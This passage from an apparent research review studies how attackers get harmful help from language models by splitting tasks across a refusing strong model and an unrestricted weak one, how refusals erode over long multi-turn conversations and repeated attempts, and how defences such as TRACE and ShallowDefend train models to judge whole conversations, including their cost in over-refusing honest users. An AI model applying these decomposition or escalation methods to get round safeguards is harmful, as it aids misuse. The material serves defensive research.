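Each collection leaves out attackers for a different reason. Talos could study only people who had exposed their files, and careful attackers are less likely to do that. OALABS had the files of only one intruder, which survived because the server's owner copied them before cleaning up. Anthropic could report only the operations it had detected, and it chose the most notable and novel of these, which it says "aren't typical misuse".

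The omissions could bias the evidence in both directions. People who gave up after the first refusal are unlikely to appear in any of the three collections, so the collections probably understate how often training works. Anthropic's report would also miss people who split a task well enough to avoid suspicion, or who moved to a model on their own computer at the start. That could make decomposition look rarer or less successful than it is.

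Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This larger sample depends less on a few striking cases, but it still includes only accounts the company had already noticed. It cannot show how many attackers went unnoticed, or how many legitimate users asked for the same help.

The cases show that people use both methods outside the laboratory, and that when one model refuses, they often have another way to continue. The cases do not show how much splitting a task helps by itself, because no attacker in these accounts ran the same task both whole and in pieces under comparable conditions.

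## Experiments that combine a safe model with a weaker, unrestricted one

In laboratory experiments, researchers can run the same harmful task whole and in pieces and compare the results, which isn't possible with attackers' logs. The best-known experiments give the attacker a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one, usually open-weight, that complies with almost anything. The attacker sends the hard but harmless parts of the task to the capable model and the easy but harmful parts to the weaker one.

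### The first results, with models from 2023 and 2024

Jones and colleagues formalized this kind of attack in 2024 and presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their attacker has a set of models and, at each turn, picks one, sends it a prompt, reads the output and decides what to do next. The attacker succeeds by producing an output with some harmful property, such as a working program that contains a planted security flaw. If the set contains only one model, this is ordinary misuse. A second model helps only if its strengths differ from those of the first.

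The team tested four kinds of task. In the first, a version of Claude 3 wrote a sound program and a weak model added a flaw. In the second, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a person doing some activity, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open generator, altered the picture to show the person nude. The researchers split these two tasks by hand. The other two tasks were writing hacking scripts and tweets to turn particular people against a politician. For these, the weak model did the splitting by proposing related but harmless tasks for the strong model to solve.

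| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| Nude images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
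| Nude images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Nude images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12% | 1% | 54% |

The strong model in these rows is Claude 3 Opus for text and DALL-E 3 for images. The team tested some models alone in two ways, giving the model either the whole task at once or every part of the split task, and the table shows the better result. Llama 2 70B reached only 3% even with the task split, so splitting alone does not explain the jump to 43%. Claude almost always refused to produce flawed code, while most of the weak models tried and usually failed.

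The weak model still had to be capable enough to complete the task. Llama 2 13B reached only 4% with Claude 3 Opus's help. Mistral and Mixtral scored about the same alone, but Mistral gained 25 percentage points from the combination and Mixtral only 6, so a weak model's score when working alone doesn't reliably predict how much it will gain from help.

The tweet experiment is the least realistic because GPT-4 simulated the targets, using old tweets from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation. Combining models improved the result by 5% when the tweets had to influence one simulated person and by 33% when they had to influence two. GPT-4 also judged the code and the scripts, and some of the researchers struggled to tell whether code was correct without a model's help. The researchers judged the images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. Errors in judging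 could easily move a rate by a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

These figures are out of date because all the models are old. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer strong models did not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues printed. An attacker has no reason to split a task if a strong model will do all of it on request.

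### Questions that strong models refuse and weak models cannot answer

Brown and colleagues built a harder test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), which they released in June 2025 and later extended to newer models such as GPT-5. They wanted questions with three properties:

- Strong, safety-trained models refuse them. Otherwise the attacker can simply ask, and the test cannot show whether splitting gets around a safeguard.
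- Weak models get them wrong. Otherwise the attacker does not need the strong model.
- A strong model without refusals can answer them. If no model knows the answer, a failed attack says nothing about safeguards.

Existing tests lacked these properties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, and kept 4,042 biology questions on which several strong models agreed on the answer. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of these, and 50 remained after the team removed the questions that weak models could usually answer. Another 15 questions covered cybersecurity.

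The team measured uplift by subtraction. If $T$ is the set of tasks, $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ the share that the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ the share that the weak model gets right alone, then

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

The main weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. In the attack, it split each question into pieces, sent them to the strong model and chose an option based on the replies. The team compared this attack with four jailbreaks, allowing each method at most twelve calls to the strong model. The last column below shows results for a version of Qwen that the team trained on harmless questions to split questions better.

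| Strong model | Whole question, asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

GPT-5 gave an attacker an uplift of about 26 points, compared with about 49 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's row shows a gain of 50 points because it scored 1% on direct questions, where refusals count as wrong answers. An attacker who guessed would get about 25%. In a control where Qwen answered the pieces itself, it scored 28 to 33%, so GPT-5's answers added roughly 20 points. Splitting did not improve reasoning in general, since it lowered accuracy on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model was willing to answer whole.

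Jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway. Against GPT-5, the best jailbreak scored 19%, which is worse than guessing, while splitting scored 51%. Training against jailbreaks seems to have worked well on GPT-5 but to have given much less protection against splitting. Splitting gave less uplift on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place.

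### Measuring leaked information

BSD counts how often the attacker gets the right option. Glukhov and colleagues define a finer measure, based on how much an attacker learns from all the answers together.

Suppose that an attacker wants the answer to a harmful question $q$, and let $A_q$ be the set of answers that nobody should learn from the model. Before the attack, the attacker gives each possible answer $a$ a probability $p(a \mid q)$. The attacker then asks the model $k$ other questions. Call the collected questions and replies $h^k$, and the attacker's updated probability $p(a \mid h^k, q)$. The leaked information is

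$$s(q, h^k) = \sum_{a \in A_q} p(a \mid h^k, q)\, \log \frac{p(a \mid h^k, q)}{p(a \mid q)}.$$

As in the comparison with a jailbreak, a rise in the attacker's confidence counts more when the final confidence is high. Confidence in a harmless or mistaken answer adds nothing.

Suppose an attacker wants to answer a question with four equally likely options, one of them correct and dangerous to know. Each of three permitted replies rules out one wrong option. After the first reply, the attacker's confidence in the correct option is one third and the score is about 0.10, using natural logarithms. After the second, the confidence is one half and the score is 0.35. The third leaves only the correct option, and the score rises to 1.39. A filter that checked each reply for the forbidden answer would have passed all three.

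Glukhov and colleagues call a model safe in this sense if the expected leakage stays below some limit $\varepsilon$ for any $k$ questions the attacker chooses and any initial beliefs within an assumed range. When the questions arrive in separate contexts, the defence has to limit the leakage from each reply without access to the others. They bound the total leakage by $k$ times the limit per reply, plus a term for how the replies depend on each other. Even if that term is zero, using this bound to keep the total below 1 across 20 questions means keeping the leakage from each reply below 0.05.

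A simple way to meet such a limit is to answer with probability $t$ and otherwise return nothing, where $t$ is the limit divided by the leakage of the worst possible reply. If that reply would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the model may answer only one time in ten, even when the user asking is honest. A better defence could withhold less, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence of this kind restricts how much an honest user can learn when the useful knowledge and the dangerous knowledge are largely the same.

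The measure works better as a definition than as a practical test. A developer would need a list of dangerous answers and a fair idea of what attackers already believe, and could not realistically check every combination of questions. In the experiments for the version published in 2025, Glukhov and colleagues used 744 WMDP questions that safety filters flagged as dangerous, and found that decomposition still worked on a model retrained to forget such knowledge. Brown and colleagues object that splitting WMDP questions gains nothing because strong models answer them when asked. That is not quite fair, since the filters would have blocked the original questions, but it does mean the results are better evidence about getting past filters than about getting past a model's own refusals.

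### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil essay, which came out before any of these experiments, argues more broadly that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model. The model has no access to the malicious purpose of a phishing email, for example. Someone planning a biological attack would likewise ask mostly about synthetic biology in general. Propaganda does not even need false statements, because a model can summarise a news story accurately and the propagandist can add the misleading frame afterwards. For phishing, the outside defences would be email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

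The experiments support the premise about missing context. Brown and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard, a model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, could separate pieces of BSD questions from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen unsafe request above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

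A larger model improved from 0.71 to 0.86 when it could read a user's most suspicious requests together. This fits the essay's claim that misuse is easier to recognise from an account's history than from one request. But an attacker could still drive up the number of false alarms by mixing in many innocent requests.

Whether the model's lack of context means that training it achieves little depends on what attackers could do without the strong model and on how useful the pieces are.

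### Whether the uplift lasts as open-weight models improve

If an attacker's own model can do the whole task, the strong model adds nothing. Brown and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker much larger open-weight models. Qwen3-235B scored 73% on the biology questions both with and without GPT-5's help. With that help, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% to 78% and Llama 3.1 405B from 34% to 71%, but Llama's low starting score was partly due to its own refusals. An attacker could remove those refusals with a modest amount of extra training, and so get part of that gain without GPT-5.

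The zero uplift for Qwen3 also calls for some caution. The correct answers were those that a group of models agreed on, and the group included a Qwen3 model, which may have inflated Qwen3's score when it worked alone. Qwen3 gained 12 points when Gemini 2.5 replaced GPT-5. Still, the uplift was clearly smaller for the capable models that seldom refused than for Qwen2.5-7B.

Other evidence suggests the gap has narrowed in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. The model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Unrestricted versions of open models are also easy to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have adapted many open-weight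 models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards, and describes the methods for preventing this as immature.

Attackers can succeed more often even as the uplift from the safe model shrinks. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-72B together answered 78% of the questions, compared with 51% for GPT-5 and the small Qwen, even though GPT-5 contributed less to the stronger pair. Jones and colleagues predicted that combinations would become more dangerous as both kinds of model improved. They may well be right about the success rate but wrong about how much of it the safe model accounts for. If so, all defences around the closed model become less useful, including monitors and identity checks as well as refusal training.

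The uplift probably will not disappear altogether. Brown and colleagues point out that a company's service may run a hundred times faster than an attacker's own hardware, and may connect the model to tools or private data. These advantages would help most with long projects. Small models are also bound to get better at any fixed set of questions. BSD uses questions selected for being too hard for small models in 2025, so a near-zero uplift on it does not rule out a large one on tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

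### How closely the questions resemble real projects

Fifty multiple-choice questions are a small sample, and an answer key based on agreement between models may contain errors. The larger problem is the multiple-choice format, because a vague hint can be enough to eliminate the wrong answers, while someone building a weapon has to get every necessary step right, obtain materials and notice when something has failed. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about biology, where they consider laboratory work a much harder obstacle than finding information. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a framework for testing biology assistants, also warns that benchmark results do not establish how likely misuse is or whether a safeguard reduces biological risk.

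The test could also understate the danger. Its attacker was a small model with twelve calls, while a determined person could spend weeks following up on unclear answers, check them against published papers and draw on some expertise of their own. In 2026, researchers moved on to a version with agents, which is closer to how people work on real projects.

Brown and colleagues motivate their work with a real case. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had reportedly asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. These questions resemble pieces of a split-up task, so the case is evidence that people ask for such pieces. But it is weak evidence that the answers help them much, because at least some should be easy to find with a search engine. For the same reason, the case would probably fail the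 benchmark's own requirement that the attacker need a strong model.

The programming tasks of Jones and colleagues are closer to a finished product, since a flawed program can do harm as it stands. But those tasks were short, and the one with the planted flaw had an obvious place to split. Real projects often have no such place, and a person who cannot do a task may not know how to divide it. That skill matters, since in Brown and colleagues' experiments the small Qwen model's success with o3 rose from 52% to 69% after it learned to split questions better.

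### What refusal training still achieved

Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they do not consider aligning models useless, and BSD gives a rough idea of what safety training achieved. The team kept only questions on which several strong models agreed, so a strong model with no refusals would presumably get most of them right. Because of GPT-5's safety training, the attacker with the small model had to split the questions and got 51% right, when guessing alone would have got about a quarter. On this view, training was insufficient but still prevented a good deal.

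Part of that protection came from the models refusing the pieces. Before the team improved the splitting, GPT-5 answered 48% of the pieces it received and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. Both models refused far more often than Liao and colleagues found with their neutral-sounding questions. The subject may explain some of the difference, since developers train models to be especially careful about dangerous biology. Clumsy splitting probably explains some of it too, because a small model sometimes leaves the harmful aim visible in the pieces. Safety-trained models can refuse such pieces, but they will catch fewer as attackers' models get better at writing them.

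Safeguards may also stop people who would not go to this much trouble. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues this for open-weight models, using an economic model of release decisions. In that model, safeguards that experts can remove are still worthwhile if the casual misuse they deter outweighs the hindrance to defensive work. The paper derives this condition from assumptions and does not measure how many people give up. The cases in which people returned to Claude after a refusal, or looked for an uncensored model, don't show how many gave up either, because they include only people the refusal did not deter.

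It is unknown how much these refusals hinder honest users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered nearly all the ordinary WMDP questions, so it was not refusing all discussion of biology. But Brown and colleagues did not test the models on the same pieces presented as requests from researchers with a legitimate need for them. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether GPT-5 blocked half of the pieces because it detected something suspicious in them or because it refuses such questions from everyone.

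## Training a model to judge the whole conversation

Training is most likely to work when an attacker sends all the pieces in one conversation, because the model can then read all of them before it gives the last answer. If the model still fails, it had the information but did not use it, and training can correct that kind of failure.

Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals on single harmful requests, so safety training could still improve. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that read both images and text. Safety training had worked well on single questions, but the models still gave harmful answers fairly often in conversations.

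### How refusals weaken in long conversations

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), Salmani and Lewis measured how safely three open-weight models respond to a user who persists with a harmful request. They used two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the model being tested played the user, and a classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every answer as safe or unsafe.

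In the short conversations, each side wrote two versions of every message, and the researchers followed every branch until the model had answered six times. In the long ones, they followed 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request, and the model answered 51 times in each conversation. The table gives the share of safe answers.

| Model | Request | First answer | Sixth answer | 51st answer |
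|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the loss came within the first six answers. The lowest figure, 15%, was for medical advice, where it is less clear what counts as unsafe. But even on weapons, no model stayed above 44%.

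The simulated user's messages tended to look safer as the conversation went on, while the model's answers became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model was responding to the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier concessions. That is plausible, but a follow-up question can look innocent and still build on a harmful answer. The classifier may also have judged late answers more harshly because of the conversation around them. The study does not separate the effects of length, repetition and earlier concessions, and its two requests are too few to show how common the problem is.

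This user pursued one harmful aim throughout and did not need to split it into harmless parts. The result is still relevant because the models usually recognised the harm at the start and later helped anyway. Agents have a similar weakness. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran 176 harmful prompts and found that completion of the harmful tasks was up to 107.1% higher when an automated attacker worked over several turns than when it gave the instruction in a single prompt.

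### How a reward can cover a whole conversation

The standard RLHF objective does not include the user's purpose. But researchers who build conversations for training know the purpose behind each one. They can label a conversation $b = 0$ if the purpose is harmful and $b = 1$ if it is honest, and make the reward depend on $b$.

Write the conversation up to the user's message at turn $t$ as

$$\tau_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \ldots, u_t),$$

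where the $u$'s are the user's messages and the $a$'s the model's answers. The reward for the next answer is then $r(\tau_t, a_t, b)$. The model reads $\tau_t$ but never reads $b$, so it has to infer the purpose from the conversation.

In the simplest version, the model either refuses or complies, and gets a reward of 1 if its choice matches the label and 0 otherwise. Let $p(\tau_t)$ be the share of harmful conversations among all training conversations that look like $\tau_t$. Refusing then gives an average reward of $p(\tau_t)$ and complying gives $1 - p(\tau_t)$, so the model does best by refusing whenever $p(\tau_t)$ is above one half. This kind of reward can teach the model to help shorten an email in most conversations, but to refuse the same request when the user has spent ten messages imitating a bank.

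The model learns from the label only which patterns tend to accompany a harmful purpose. It doesn't receive the label after training.

Developers also have to choose which turns to reward. Zhu and colleagues give one reward for the whole conversation but count some turns more than others:

$$r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \left( 0.1\, r_t^{\text{help}} + r_t^{\text{safe}} \right).$$

Here another model scores each answer for helpfulness and safety. To set the weights $\alpha_t$, the method samples eight responses at each turn and measures how much their safety varies. A turn with both safe and unsafe answers gets more weight, because the model does not yet respond consistently there. Oddly, a turn where all eight answers are equally unsafe gets the lowest possible weight, because their safety does not vary. On two models with about seven billion parameters, the training cut attack success by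 more than 10% and raised helpfulness scores by at least 13%.

### TRACE: comparing two readings of the user's intent

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to write down its judgement of the conversation before every answer. The method, published in August 2026, has four steps:

1. The model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation so far. It chooses from eleven cues, such as a claim of authority, gradual escalation, or the splitting of a task into innocent-looking parts.
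2. It makes the best case for a harmless reading of the user's intent and the best case for a harmful one, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It takes the action that goes with the score: full help for 1 or 2, a limited and cautious answer for 3, and refusal for 4 or 5.

Writing out both readings should keep the model from settling on one too early. Otherwise, it might refuse just because the topic is sensitive, or answer just because the tone is innocent.

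To build the training data, the team collected 4,000 hostile conversations by running five automated attack methods against existing models, covering 300 harmful goals. It reserved 120 of those goals for the final test. The team also added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 about sensitive but harmless topics. It then cut each conversation off after every user message, so one with six user messages gave six examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the cues, scores and correct action for each example. When the correct action was to refuse, the team replaced the original answer with a safe one.

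Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study, first learned to imitate about 12,500 of these examples. Reinforcement learning on another 5,700 followed. For each example the model wrote eight responses, and each response $i$ received three rewards. Training made a response more likely if its total advantage was positive:

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = 0.3\big(R_{\text{risk}}^{(i)} - \bar{R}_{\text{risk}}\big) + 0.2\big(R_{\text{cue}}^{(i)} - \bar{R}_{\text{cue}}\big) + 0.5\big(R_{\text{act}}^{(i)} - \bar{R}_{\text{act}}\big).$$

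A bar marks the average over the eight responses, so the model learns from how its responses compare with each other.

The reward $R_{\text{risk}}$ depends on how closely the model's risk score matches Claude's. An exact match earns 1. The penalty is 0.2 for a score that is one too high, 0.4 for a score that is one too low, and 1 for an error of two or more. Small underestimates are penalized more than small overestimates because missing an attack is more dangerous.

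For the cues, let $N$ be the number that Claude listed, $C$ the number that the model found correctly, $M$ the number it missed and $H$ the number it made up. Then

$$R_{\text{cue}} = \max\left(\frac{C - 0.5\,(M + H)}{N},\; -1\right).$$

If Claude listed no cues, the model earns 1 for listing none and loses 0.5 for each one it invents, down to a minimum of −1.

The largest weight goes to what the model does:

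$$R_{\text{act}} = 0.2\,R_{\text{match}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{answer}}.$$

$R_{\text{match}}$ is 1 if the chosen action fits the model's own risk score and −1 if it does not. $R_{\text{answer}}$ depends on a separate judge model that checks whether the answer suits the correct action. If full help is correct, a refusal lowers the reward by 1. If refusal is correct, the judge assesses how far the model complied, whether the answer was practically useful, and how harmful it was.

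Suppose the correct risk score is 4 and Claude found two cues. One response gets everything right and refuses, so its weighted reward is 1. Another gives a score of 3, finds one of the cues, chooses caution and then writes a fully harmful answer. It gets −0.4 for risk, 0.25 for cues and −0.6 for action, for a weighted total of −0.37. Training will strongly favour the first response, mostly because the second gives a harmful answer.

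The team tested the trained model on the 120 goals it had set aside, using seven automated attack methods. It then repeated the training on a second model, Qwen3-8B. The table gives attack success before and after training.

| Attack method | In the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | yes | 90.8% → 20.8% | 97.5% → 19.2% |
| Crescendo | yes | 74.2% → 14.2% | 89.2% → 14.2% |
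| ActorAttack | yes | 45.0% → 4.2% | 37.5% → 2.5% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | yes | 98.3% → 21.7% | 93.3% → 25.0% |
| ICON | yes | 86.7% → 1.7% | 100.0% → 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | no | 80.8% → 20.0% | 89.9% → 15.0% |
| AMA | no | 48.3% → 19.2% | 31.7% → 19.2% |
| Average | | 74.9% → 14.5% | 77.0% → 13.8% |

Imitation alone brought the Llama model's average down to 29.0%, and reinforcement learning then halved that. The best of six other defences the team tried, a reasoning method called STAIR, let 31.4% of the attacks through and fully answered only 53% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

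The TRACE model fully answered 93.3% of those requests, compared with 93.0% before training. It also kept its general ability. Its scores fell by up to two points on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rose by almost seven points on a fifth.

The model's written judgements also changed as the attacks unfolded. It flagged at least one cue in 4% of hostile conversations at the first turn and in 85% by the seventh. It chose full help 97% of the time at the first turn and refused 76% of the time by the seventh. In harmless conversations it flagged almost no cues at any point.

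### ShallowDefend: committing to a decision before answering

ShallowDefend, published in October 2026, starts from a weakness in ordinary safety training. This training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. If the answer opens cooperatively, the model tends to continue much as it would without safety training. An attacker can therefore get around the training before the model writes anything harmful, by steering the conversation until a cooperative opening seems natural.

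In *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model begins its response with a short assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause real harm. It then writes an explicit decision to comply or refuse, followed by the answer. Because a language model generates each word based on the words before it, the decision influences everything that follows.

Half of the training conversations were harmful ones produced by five attack methods, and half were harmless ones from a public collection of everyday dialogues. The user's messages were fixed, but the model wrote its own answer at each turn. The reward depended only on its answer at the last turn, which is where the request arrives in the harmful conversations. The team tried two versions of this reward.

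The external reward comes from a classifier that reads the conversation and the final answer and gives a score of 1 or 0. The model gets a 1 in a harmful conversation if it refuses or redirects the user without giving harmful content, and in a harmless conversation if it helps. This version allows safe redirection as a third decision, besides refusing and helping.

The self-verified reward needs no classifier, because a simple rule compares the model's stated decision with the label that the conversation already carries:

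$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the decision is to refuse and } b = 0, \text{ or to comply and } b = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rule also gives 0 if no answer follows the decision. Otherwise, a model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. The model can't choose safe redirection here because the rule requires a single correct label, and both refusal and redirection can be right in a harmful conversation.

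For each conversation, the model produces sixteen responses, and training compares their scores. If twelve score 1 and four score 0, the average is 0.75, so training makes the twelve above it more likely and the four below it less likely. If all sixteen make the same decision, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

The self-verified reward takes little compute and avoids a classifier's mistakes, but it ignores the content of the answer, so a model could in principle write "refuse" and then help. Ma and colleagues found little sign of this. When they forced an untrained model's decision to "refuse", every answer was safe. When they forced it to "comply", the untrained models mostly complied, but the trained models' answers were still far safer, so training had evidently changed the answers as well as the label.

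The next table shows attack success as 100% minus the published share of safe answers. The second column averages five sets of attacks, and the third gives the result for the hardest set, which people wrote by hand. The last two columns show how often the model refused harmless requests in two standard tests.

| Model | All attacks | Human-written attacks | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
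| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 40.1% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, self-verified reward | 9.6% | 41.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama, external reward | 7.1% | 28.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53.9% | 77.7% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, self-verified reward | 6.6% | 24.8% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen, external reward | 12.4% | 36.9% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

Neither reward is better on both models, and the team could not explain why. Asking the untrained Llama to assess and decide helped only a little, so most of its improvement came from training. The same instructions without training accounted for slightly more than half of Qwen's improvement.

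When the team removed the decision and kept the assessment, the trained Llama model did worse than the original against human-written attacks. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less but led to more refusals of harmless requests. Assessing the user's intent seems to do little good unless the model has to act on its conclusion.

Both models' average scores on six standard tests of general ability stayed within a point of the original, but these tests were unlikely to detect a loss because they leave out the chat format in which the model makes its decisions. Llama's score on a separate test of conversation quality fell from 6.2 out of 10 to 5.9 with the self-verified reward and 5.2 with the external one. Qwen's score rose, but most of the gain appeared before training and so came from the instructions.

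### The effect on honest users

Both teams trained the same Llama model and tested it on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The TRACE training slightly raised the share it fully answered, to 93.6%, while the ShallowDefend training roughly doubled the number it refused. The teams counted refusals somewhat differently, but that probably doesn't fully explain a gap this large.

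The training data probably explain this. TRACE included conversations in which someone had an innocent reason to discuss a sensitive subject, while the harmless half of ShallowDefend's data consisted of everyday dialogues. A model can distinguish everyday dialogues from attacks largely by topic, and is then likely to refuse honest people who raise the same topics as the attacks. Ma and colleagues added more harmless dialogues, but this reduced refusals only slightly, as one would expect if the new dialogues also avoided sensitive subjects.

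Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations may also make a model refuse too often. Suppose a pattern appears in 20% of attacks and 2% of honest conversations. In the training set, 91% of the conversations with this pattern are attacks, so the model should learn to refuse. But if a real service has one attack for every 1,000 honest conversations, refusing whenever the pattern appears turns away about 100 honest users for each attack it stops. A developer can correct for this by penalising wrong refusals more heavily, though more attacks will then get through.

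TRACE's good results don't cover the most important users, those whose legitimate conversations might look like attacks. Its tests of sensitive requests used single prompts with no earlier conversation. A nurse who asks step by step about overdoses, or a penetration tester who moves from scanning a network to exploiting a weakness, may have good reasons for making the same sequence of requests as an attacker. Neither team measured how often its model refuses such people. Sun and colleagues allow a defence to block at most 1% of matched benign requests, and these results don't show that either method would meet that limit. It is doubtful that ShallowDefend would, because it increased refusals on XSTest by about 10 to 19 percentage points.

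### Unfamiliar attacks and repeated attempts

Both methods gave substantial protection against attacks that were not in their training data, but the models did better against the kinds they had been trained on. The TRACE-trained Llama model let through an average of 12.5% of attacks from the five familiar methods and 19.6% from the two unfamiliar ones. For Qwen, the success rate of the unfamiliar AMA method fell only from 31.7% to 19.2%.

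Attacks written by people were harder to stop than attacks generated by programs. Between a quarter and two fifths of the human-written attacks still worked against the ShallowDefend models, even though they followed fixed scripts that stayed the same whatever the model answered. A real attacker who is refused can try something else, as many of those in Anthropic's and Talos's records did. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their models against attackers who adapt.

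The TRACE team did use attacks that adapt, and also measured the effort they took. For each method, the team divided the attacker's average effort by the success rate to get the effort needed per success. Training raised this by a factor of 3 to 122 for the Llama model. The highest figure is very imprecise because it comes from the ICON method, which succeeded on only two of the 120 goals after training. Even five times the effort might discourage a person working by hand, but it would matter much less to someone running an automated attack.

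Repeated attempts remain a problem even for a model that judges the whole conversation, because each attempt starts a new conversation and the model can't see the attempts it has already refused. In a separate test, an automated jailbreak that used single prompts succeeded against the TRACE-trained Llama model on 11.7% of goals within three attempts and on 38.3% within ten. For the TRACE-trained Qwen model, the figures were 5.8% and 16.7%. Without the training, ten attempts succeeded on more than 90% of goals for both models.

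Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the list of cues could try to avoid them or to manipulate the written judgement.

### Attacks without a harmful last request

The conversations in these studies are mostly jailbreaks spread over several turns, leading up to a request that the model should refuse. ShallowDefend makes this explicit by rewarding only the turn when the harmful request arrives.

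A decomposition attack does not need such a turn, even when all the pieces arrive in one conversation. If each answer is harmless on its own, the tests behind these success rates might count the conversation as safe, even though the attacker has everything they need.

TRACE is better equipped than ShallowDefend to handle misuse split into harmless-looking tasks, because task-splitting is one of its cues and it learns from every turn. A model might recognise the pattern by the fourth or fifth question and withhold the remaining answers, but it would already have given the first few, which may include some of the hard ones. In the TRACE tests the model almost always helped at the first turn, which is right, because an attack and an honest conversation often begin the same way. How much protection remains depends on how many of the later pieces the attacker needs and whether another source could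 supply them.

Developers could test this directly by using conversations in which every answer is acceptable by itself and scoring what the attacker can do with all the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues' measure of leaked information works this way. A developer could use it to reward a model for keeping the total leaked low, though this would make the method similar to training that limits detail for everyone.

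### Larger models and agents

All the models trained in these studies have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the methods may well work better on larger ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the judgements that the TRACE models learned to imitate, so at least one much larger model could already recognise these attacks when asked to. A large model may therefore need less teaching about what manipulation looks like and more practice in acting on it while answering. But developers have already trained large models extensively against jailbreaks, so the improvement would probably be smaller than a fall from 75% to 15%.

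Agents are further from what the teams tested, since neither TRACE nor ShallowDefend included tools. Besides dialogue, an agent's context contains files, program output and a record of its own actions. These can be valuable evidence of misuse, as in the bulk-email and surveillance-camera sessions that Talos found. Training on such sessions seems to be one of the most promising uses of these methods.

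It would also take more computation. TRACE writes about 250 extra tokens, or word fragments, before an answer in a harmless conversation and about 520 during an attack. In the camera sessions, the agent took more than 4,200 actions. Writing a judgement before each one would have taken over a million tokens, so a developer would probably have the agent judge only at intervals or before risky steps. A separate monitoring model could do some of the judging.

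### Pieces sent in separate conversations

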